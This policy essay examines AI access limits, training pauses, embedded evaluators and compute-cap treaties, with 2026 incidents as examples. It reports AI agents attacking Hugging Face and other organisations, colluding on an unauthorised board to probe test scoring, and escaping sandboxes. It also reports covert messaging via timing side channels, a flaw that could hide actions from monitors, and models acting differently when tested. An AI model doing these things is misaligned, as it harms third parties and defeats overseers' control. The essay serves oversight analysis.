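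One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to the Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic removed a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked, a source close to Anthropic said. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also cites a source close to Anthropic, who said the government had not needed to threaten export controls. Still, the dispute damaged officials' trust in Anthropic shortly before the Fable 5 release. It also suggests that the two sides had not agreed on who could add a name to the list.

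The more organisations are approved to use a model, the more likely it is that at least one should have been refused. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 11 per cent with 12 organisations, 41 per cent with 52, and 88 per cent with 213, roughly the size of the Glasswing list after the additions. Each organisation may also have thousands of employees, any of whom could share a password or have one stolen. A bigger list therefore needs closer monitoring of what users do, as well as better checks on who they are.

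That monitoring means keeping logs long enough to investigate, looking for accounts whose behaviour doesn't fit their stated purpose, and cutting off access quickly. Customers lose some privacy, and Anthropic says its 30-day retention rule has hurt it with customers. Better vetting would also help users. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from doing many tasks that security professionals do every day, and says it will keep doing so until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

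OpenAI used a similar division for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The version on general release refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers gets the full abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The general public can therefore use most of the model's abilities. But OpenAI has to maintain both the classifiers that keep the public from the hacking abilities and the checks on the testers, and those checks hardly matter if the classifiers fail.

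People disagree about who should choose the approved users. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers." An executive order of 2 June sets up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose the first users. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to use against those that don't follow the process, so it may not be voluntary in practice.

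Reddie, by contrast, worries that limits on use turn companies into gatekeepers, because they can see who is asking for what, and their commercial interests may not match the public's. A company that vets its own customers loses revenue each time it refuses one. Officials don't have that conflict, but they may favour some companies over others, and they need staff who can tell a real security firm from a front. In either case, someone outside the company has to be able to check who has been approved.

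### Ways round a limit

Even if no one is approved by mistake, users can still get round a limit. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy because of concerns about privacy and children's access to ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service there and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The authority aimed to protect personal data, not to prevent dangerous uses of AI, but the ban still shows how ordinary users respond when a government closes a popular AI service in one country.

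Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected hourly records of the code produced by more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italian output after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if Italian output had fallen from 10 units to 5 while output elsewhere fell from 10 to 9, they would have attributed a drop of 4 units to the ban. The method assumes that output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

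Researchers studying Italy's ban on ChatGPT found that Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. To see whether people were evading the ban, they used daily data on Google searches and on Tor, software that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a weighted average of other countries chosen to match its pattern before the ban. Searches for tools to get around the ban and use of those tools both rose significantly in Italy. The timing suggests that programmers took a couple of days to find a way back to ChatGPT.

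The data don't show that the programmers who recovered were the people who used evasion tools. Some programmers may have gone back to their old methods, and people who weren't programmers may account for much of the rise in Tor use. The size of the fall is also doubtful. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists covering more than 36,000 GitHub users, found that less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that people turned to evasion tools does not depend on either productivity result.

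The Italian ban depended on location, which a user can disguise in minutes with free software. Anthropic's shutdown in June left no such gap because it applied to everybody, but a government that limits all users also shuts out the harmless majority. If it limits only some users, they can evade the limit unless the company can identify them. Checking identity documents would make evasion harder, with some loss of privacy and convenience. People who want a model for serious crime or espionage will also try harder to get around a limit than an Italian programmer who wants it for work.

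A competitor can also use false accounts for distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could be normal for a busy programmer, so a monitor would have to notice that many accounts were behaving alike. Anthropic competes with these companies and did not publish enough for outsiders to confirm the accusation. It now routes Fable 5 requests that look like distillation attempts to a weaker model. If the copying works, the original developer's limits on users do not apply to the copy, which may also lack the original's safeguards.

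### Models that nobody has released

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

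A limit on release would not have applied, because the agents were running in a test of the kind a cautious company does before releasing a model. They also had no customers whom OpenAI could have vetted, refused or cut off. The executive order's 30 days of government access would not have helped much, since a developer can run a model internally for months before that period begins. An order like the one on Fable 5 would have covered slightly more, because it applied to the company's foreign employees, but an American employee could still have started the same test.

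Limits on release can even increase internal use. A company barred from selling a model can still run it, and has more computing power free to do so. It might use the model for research or test it for longer, with fewer outsiders able to notice a fault. Whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on how well the company isolates and monitors its own systems. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, and by then the victim had already disclosed it publicly.

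Existing law barely covers this. California's SB 53 requires companies to give officials summaries of what they think might go wrong internally, but officials are not alerted through these summaries when something does. To address the danger in July, a rule would have had to cover the test itself, for example by requiring an independent party to check that the agents were isolated and to monitor their network traffic while they ran.

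## Pauses and what the time is used for

The fourth premise, that someone must use evidence to decide whether to lift or tighten a restriction, matters most for pauses, because people who agree to a pause usually expect it to end. An export control can stay in force for years without a new decision, but a pause in training ends only when someone orders the restart, and without findings that person would be guessing.

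### When delay is worth having

In Gan's model, a month's pause reduces danger only if that month's safety research removes more danger than the wait adds. Testers can also use the time to build new tests, and legislators can set up an agency. Banks and hospitals can repair the software flaws that a new model is good at exploiting, which helps even if the AI company wastes the time. The length of the pause has to suit the work. A few weeks may be enough to rebuild a test environment, but not to recruit and train a federal inspectorate.

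Delay can also be the aim of a pause. If a catastrophe is inevitable, postponing it by a year gives everyone alive another year, and this argument for a pause doesn't depend on tests or an exit condition. The delay would also postpone any medicines that AI would have helped develop. The pauses described below had the narrower purpose of making time for particular work.

### What goes into an exit condition

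An exit condition gives a pause an end point that someone can check, rather than "until it is safe". It specifies a measurement, the result that counts as a pass, who takes the measurement and who has authority to act on it. It also needs a default in case no result arrives. If testing is slow or unfunded, a pause with a fixed end date lets developers resume without a result, while a pause that lasts until the tests are done keeps them stopped, perhaps for years.

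Choosing the passing result is hard. Suppose a company has stopped training because an AI agent escaped from its test environment. It will resume if red-team agents, AI systems told to try to break out, fail in all n attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. If all n do fail, the company can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p above about 3/n. After 3,000 failed attempts, for example, probably no more than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed.

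An escape rate of one in 1,000 may not be good enough. If agents have a million opportunities to escape during a training run and try every time, that rate means 1,000 escapes. Getting the upper limit down to one escape would take about three million tests with no escapes, using red-team agents at least as resourceful as the model in training. The company would do better to test a second layer of protection as well. If its monitors independently miss one escape in 100, only 10 of the 1,000 would go unnoticed.

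### Two pauses in biology

In a July 1974 letter, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from animal viruses into bacteria that might then infect people. They also set out how the pause might end. They asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

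About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with graded containment, in which the precautions depended on the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and the participants agreed that a few experiments should not go ahead. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound the institutions it funded, and its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed the difficult cases.

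Beginning in the late 1970s, the NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in. In one set of experiments, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. Much of the useful testing therefore happened after the pause ended, under containment that let the work continue while people were still unsure how dangerous it was.

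Asilomar is a favourable case for pauses. Few laboratories could do the experiments, there was little money in them yet, and the researchers who had stopped were keen to agree on terms for starting again. They were also judging their own field. Because the danger proved smaller than they feared, the lack of a disaster is weak evidence that the containment would have worked against a serious danger.

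The US pause on gain-of-function research, meaning work that can make a pathogen more dangerous, lasted much longer. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. A federal advisory board studied the problem, and the NIH commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to write a long assessment of the risks and benefits.

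In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. The pause lasted another 19 months, until the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure in December 2017 for reviewing such projects before funding them.

By early 2023 the department had reviewed three projects. Funders had to refer a project only if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create a more dangerous pathogen, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that year that the department had no clear standard for deciding this. Perhaps few proposals were dangerous, but if funders seldom referred those that were, even excellent reviewers would have had little effect.

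On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, a day before a broader review policy from the previous administration was due to take effect. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. The deadline passed in early September without a replacement. A deadline puts little pressure on officials if the pause continues when they miss it, although researchers who wanted their funding back did have a reason to complain.

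### The AI pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work more than once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the first slowdown: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and there were early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule that out and would slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards its own framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

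| OpenAI's pause | Trigger | Work done | Stated condition for ending | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, for some training of its latest models, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, attack tests | Each workload had to meet new controls | Smaller-scale work resumed |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | Small training runs and evaluations | "More evidence of alignment" | OpenAI restarted the run |
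| Training and internal running of frontier models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Large-scale attack tests, software patches | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | Training resumed without live internet access |

None of these pauses stopped all work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the August hold. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared each kind of work separately, starting with safety research, and set the strictest requirements for Astra and other models with hacking abilities. This resembles the graded containment agreed at Asilomar, except that the same company did the work, set the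 levels and decided who had met them.

Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place. Having those controls in place does not show that the models behave as intended.

OpenAI did publish some evidence on behaviour. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, went after these targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, and OpenAI could hardly have designed the test before the attack. But finding no attempts in, say, 100 tests would still be compatible with a true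 rate of up to about 3 per cent. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to the evaluation group's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects what they do.

OpenAI's clearest exit condition applies to much smaller pauses. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The larger pauses had no rule this definite about who decides, by when, and what happens if they can't.

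Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its Claude models had earlier got out of supposedly sealed tests and into other organisations' real systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts.

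Halting the tests made sense, since they were the source of the danger. But the halt also cut off some of the information Anthropic would need to judge when testing was safe again. Companies can reduce this conflict by testing the environment with a weaker model or human attackers before they put the strongest model back into it.

### The September pause

News reports differed on why OpenAI stopped again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI's own account concerns a different event, in which an agent reached an outside company's chatbot from a training environment that was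 supposed to be offline. The dates fit OpenAI's account better. OpenAI says training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which would have begun on 20 September, five days before the company disclosed the government incidents.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of its agents try to break out of their own environments. After July it had cut most internet connections but kept a few for purposes such as logging and checking identities. In almost all of these services, the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one. They passed messages to one another by manipulating a processor's temporary memory and timing how long data took to load, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

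OpenAI then patched the flaws and ended the pause with a stricter rule than it had started with. Models now train in an "offline world" of stored web pages, with no live internet access. Engadget points out that OpenAI will keep this rule until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would be. The lasting restriction therefore has an exit condition as vague as that of the pause it replaced. It has little downside while models can learn what they need offline, but the pressure to relax it will grow if they can't.

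Outsiders could not judge the restart when it happened, because OpenAI did not announce it until 23 October. The company said only that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Difficult routes could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would notice, so the claim depends heavily on the monitors.

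The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported weaknesses in that layer. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. A second test by the people who found the flaws would be a fairly obvious condition for ending a pause and would take little work.

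### What another incident shows

The September escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the August work had left at least one way out, even though it included attack tests. The later, larger campaign found many more. August's tests were therefore too weak to show that the environments were sealed, which is good evidence for the fourth premise. On their own, those tests could not have supported OpenAI's decision to lift a restriction.

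The August pause may have helped even though an agent escaped in September. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services, and the company took a week after the attack to trace it to its own systems. In September, one agent reached a chatbot through a configuration error, and OpenAI found and contained the problem itself. That looks like progress, but two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the agents were doing different things.

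Counting incidents can mislead because better monitoring finds more of them. Suppose agents escape 10 times a month and a company notices two. After a pause, they escape five times and the company notices four. Known escapes have doubled even though the actual number has halved. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. California's attorney general cites 80 incidents in a lawsuit against the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Nobody can tell from either number whether OpenAI's models are getting safer without also knowing how many tasks the agents ran, how hard people looked and when each incident took place.

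An evaluator would learn more from how an incident was discovered. If the company's monitors caught it within minutes, the monitoring worked even though the containment failed. If a victim reported it, both failed. An exit condition could therefore require, for example, that monitors catch at least 99 of 100 staged escapes that the monitoring team did not know about in advance.

### Proposals to slow down under observation

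Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed combining a slower pace of AI development with outside oversight in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He set out three steps: putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" also links a slower pace to outside oversight.

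*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each wants proof that the others are slowing too. Evaluators with access to training records could provide that proof. They could also report whether a company that has paused is using the time as it promised.

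Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture is an awkward choice because Anthropic pays it directly for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reports.

METR, a non-profit, followed on 15 October. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Evaluators with a lower tier of access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

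Altman had promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, on narrower terms.

| Evaluator and company | Staff or time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to an employee's | No approval needed; Anthropic can have limited categories of information removed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request removal of confidential material |
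| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own part, describing its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

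The ban on publishing results about internal-only models especially matters for pauses, because a paused training run usually involves an unreleased model. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research also cannot publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps mistakes and gossip out of print, but it also lets OpenAI delay or weaken a finding by declining to confirm it, though Apollo can tell readers when that happens.

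Gyges objects to the whole approach, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has only such authority as Anthropic can take away, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, which include the right to publish without approval. That right answers part of his objection, since Anthropic would find it embarrassing to expel an evaluator that could explain why. It does not answer his point about authority, because METR can report that a pause ended too early but cannot prolong one.

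Money may be less of an obstacle than Gyges's point about staffing suggests. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Evaluators who can see an AI company's secrets need security nearly as good as the company's own, and they will have to spend some of their money on it.

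OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. Transluce will send that committee its full findings, including the parts OpenAI removes from the public version.

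## The case for strict limits that need little evaluation

OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026 after tests that missed at least one way for an agent to escape. A limit that does not depend on tests would avoid that kind of mistake, and there is a serious argument for imposing one before evaluation improves. Tests cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, counting chips is easier than measuring danger, and some of the possible harm is irreversible. The institutions that could judge models properly will take years to build, so governments should cap the size of training runs now and work on evaluation while the cap holds.

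Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, give a detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which contains a draft treaty. The treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in 2023, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the cap as algorithms improve.

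### The caps in the draft treaty

The MIRI treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP worldwide. That is a tenth of the cap in the Sanders–Casar bill and about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Developers would need advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors could monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need no permission.

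People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They have published the weights of many of these models, so no treaty could recall them.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose to limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards may reveal a catastrophic ability too late. Once such a model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

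A training run can also be stopped early without a cap. Developers save copies of a model during training, and evaluators can test each copy before the run continues. Under the treaty, a technical body can ask for these copies from runs below the cap and halt a run that shows worrying abilities. This works if abilities grow gradually and the tests detect them, but supporters of a cap doubt both.

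### What tests can miss

A test of hacking ability can't reveal dangers unrelated to hacking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares AI with aviation, where engineers have long records of how aircraft fail. AI has no comparable record, and its developers keep changing it.

Forecasts don't reliably show what a larger model will be able to do. Companies can use small training experiments to estimate how well a much larger model will predict text, but MIRI points out that this score has no direct connection to a particular ability, such as doing AI research unaided. The forecast also assumes that algorithms and training data quality stay the same, and both have been improving quickly.

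Even known abilities have become hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so those tasks could not reliably measure how far above 16 hours its time horizon was.

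Scores also depend on the software that testers put around a model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with a version that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. A regulator who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated what a customer with better software could get from Astra.

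Behaviour is even harder to test, because models may act differently when they detect a test, as Apollo Research found in its work with OpenAI. All three problems make a model look less capable or better behaved than it is, although training on the test questions has the opposite effect. If most errors make models look safer than they are, averaging more tests of the same kind won't remove them.

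The best reply is that the cap rests on similar evidence. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 FLOP as the level for monitoring partly because models of that size have so far seemed harmless when people used and tested them. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, and calls the 10^24 cap a "gamble" that it takes more. If tests can miss unknown dangers, a model below the cap may also have some.

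The cap's main advantage is its safety margin. It is well below the compute used for today's best models, which MIRI does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, so it can be wrong by a large factor and still work. Evaluators can build in margins too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes lowering the compute threshold whenever a model uses less compute to match an earlier model's performance on a broad set of tests, and adding a substantial margin because the tests are imprecise.

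Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP sets the original threshold, and two years later another model matches its scores with 2 × 10^24. The threshold falls to 2 × 10^24. If the tests could be wrong by a factor of three, regulators divide by three and set it at about 7 × 10^23. This requires much less of the tests than a decision to release a model does, because they have to track how fast the whole field is progressing, not find every danger in one system.

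Besides giving evaluators more time, a halt could make evaluation more reliable. MIRI suggests that if a treaty stopped progress in algorithms and data, researchers might be able to make solid predictions about what a given amount of compute would produce.

### When the test does the damage

Testing a model for dangerous abilities means giving it the chance to use them. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began this way. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had also reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

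That is about one breach in every 47,000 runs. The rate is low, but a company that runs a million tests a year at that rate would break into about 21 organisations that had not agreed to take part. Anthropic found these cases only by going back through its records, and the review may have missed some.

Supporters of a cap can argue that it prevents this harm by keeping more capable models from being trained, so nobody has to test their hacking skills. But the models in these incidents already exist, and people could keep using them under the MIRI treaty. Somebody would still have to find out what those models can do, particularly as users discover better ways to prompt them.

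Testers can reduce the danger a good deal by running the model on a network with no physical connection to the internet, giving it imitation targets, and having people watch the traffic from outside. These precautions make tests less realistic, so a model that fails to break into an imitation bank might still break into a real one. That is usually acceptable in a hacking test, because using real targets puts strangers at risk. The breaches are a strong reason to inspect test environments before anyone uses them, but a weaker reason to stop testing, because customers would then be the first to try the model's abilities, and they would do so on live systems.

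### False assurance

Evaluation can also make people less careful. Fable 5 went on sale after thousands of hours of tests on its safeguards, yet officials effectively shut it down three days later, so they had evidently not learned enough from the tests.

Whether a weak test helps depends on what developers would have done without it. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches six of them and passes all the harmless ones. Developers then release the 94 models that pass, including four dangerous ones. The same test prevents six dangerous releases if developers would otherwise have released all 100 models, but leads to four if they would otherwise have held them all back.

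The objection therefore matters more for a cap than for ordinary product testing. A cap forbids by default, so a test that allows exceptions can only add danger, however much benefit the exceptions bring. Today most developers may release a model unless someone stops them, so even a poor test can only reduce danger, unless it persuades customers or officials to drop some other precaution.

The second worry is that the industry will come to control its testers. A tester who depends on a company for access, money or a future job has a reason to design tests that the company can pass. Independent funding would help. So would the right to publish without the company's approval, as METR can at Anthropic.

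Caps face the same pressure. France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold even though crossing it triggers only testing and reporting. Companies would fight much harder over a cap that could stop them from training a model at all. The MIRI treaty also lets its technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medicine and self-driving vehicles, even above the cap. Companies would then have a reason to describe a general-purpose model as a medical one, and officials would need expert advice to tell the difference. But a numerical limit makes special treatment easier to see, because outsiders can compare the number before and after the lobbying.

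### What a cap still needs

Under a hard cap, officials don't have to judge each new large model, but they still need an inspectorate. The table lists the main provisions of the MIRI treaty.

| Task | What the treaty provides | Evaluation of models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the ban above 10^24 FLOP | A count of operations | None |
| Approving runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors give written approval and check the methods against an approved list | Some, to decide whether to halt a run |
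| Recording chips | A register within 120 days, updated at least every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before chips move | None |
| Inspecting suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country | None |
| Punishing breaches | Loss of chips, sanctions, and military force as a last resort | None |
| Granting exemptions | Case-by-case decisions by the technical body | Some, to judge whether an activity is safe |
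| Changing the caps | Tests of models trained within the limits | Much |
| Lifting the ban | Possible conditions include years of success in solving alignment problems | Much |

Verifying compute is more practical than verifying most facts about a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that even developers have trouble verifying many of their own models' properties. Outsiders could check how much compute developers use, and roughly where, now or in the near future.

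That advantage shrinks as the cap falls. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. On their assumptions about speed, a site with 1,000 H100s, which inspectors might never find, could break the 10^24 FLOP cap in about 12 days. The same chips would take more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

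To address this, the treaty requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years of training to reach the cap. But MIRI concedes that officials probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of that size. Because a hundred such clusters working together could reach the cap in a week, the treaty also bans research into training across scattered sites.

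Negotiators face a tradeoff because lowering a compute cap widens the safety margin but makes the cap harder to enforce. As an extreme case, a reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds wrote that if a superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, one H100 could train it in 27 hours, and that it would be better to plan on not having to enforce such a limit.

Algorithmic progress makes enforcement harder every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute required to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the largest permitted undeclared cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They want to avoid monitoring home computers, so they would ban much of the research that makes AI training more efficient.

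That ban needs its own experts, because officials would have to decide, for example, whether a paper on faster training for medical software also helps general-purpose AI. Leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, by the draft's estimate, so officials could keep in touch with many of them. It would be much harder to follow the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. A cap with a research ban thus replaces some judgements about models with judgements about ideas. These may be no easier to make, and they could put researchers at risk of punishment for ordinary scientific work.

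The treaty's decision rules are also a weakness. Inspecting a suspected site requires the agreement of every member of the treaty's executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both would still have their intelligence agencies and informants, and a refusal would be suspicious but would not reveal what was in the building.

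The same veto applies to changes to the cap. The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. So even a cap that can be applied without evaluation can become too high if the people who evaluate the trend can't persuade either government to act.

### Whether a cap would be faster

The case for starting with a cap depends on governments being able to impose one sooner than they could build good evaluation. A cap can be written in one sentence, but some methods of checking compliance are much closer to ready than others, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* shows.

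Chipmakers could add licences to existing chips through software in about a year. Each licence would allow a chip a fixed number of operations, after which its owner would have to request a new licence. A well-funded government could probably tamper with that software. Tamper-resistant modules that count operations inside the chip would be far stronger but need several more years of research. In under a year, data centres could limit how many chips work together, but researchers at Google DeepMind have since trained models across sites with about a hundredth of the data traffic such training used to need.

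Experts disagree about how hard it would be to build the strongest hardware checks, the kind that rival governments could rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports views ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Scher and colleagues would not wait for this technology and would at first put inspectors inside the data centres. Where the inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A shortage of inspectors would therefore cost chip owners money and give them good reason to support paying for more. Under a pause with a fixed end date, by contrast, work can resume even if there are too few testers. But governments could find it very hard to switch off data centres that hospitals, banks and their own armed forces rely on.

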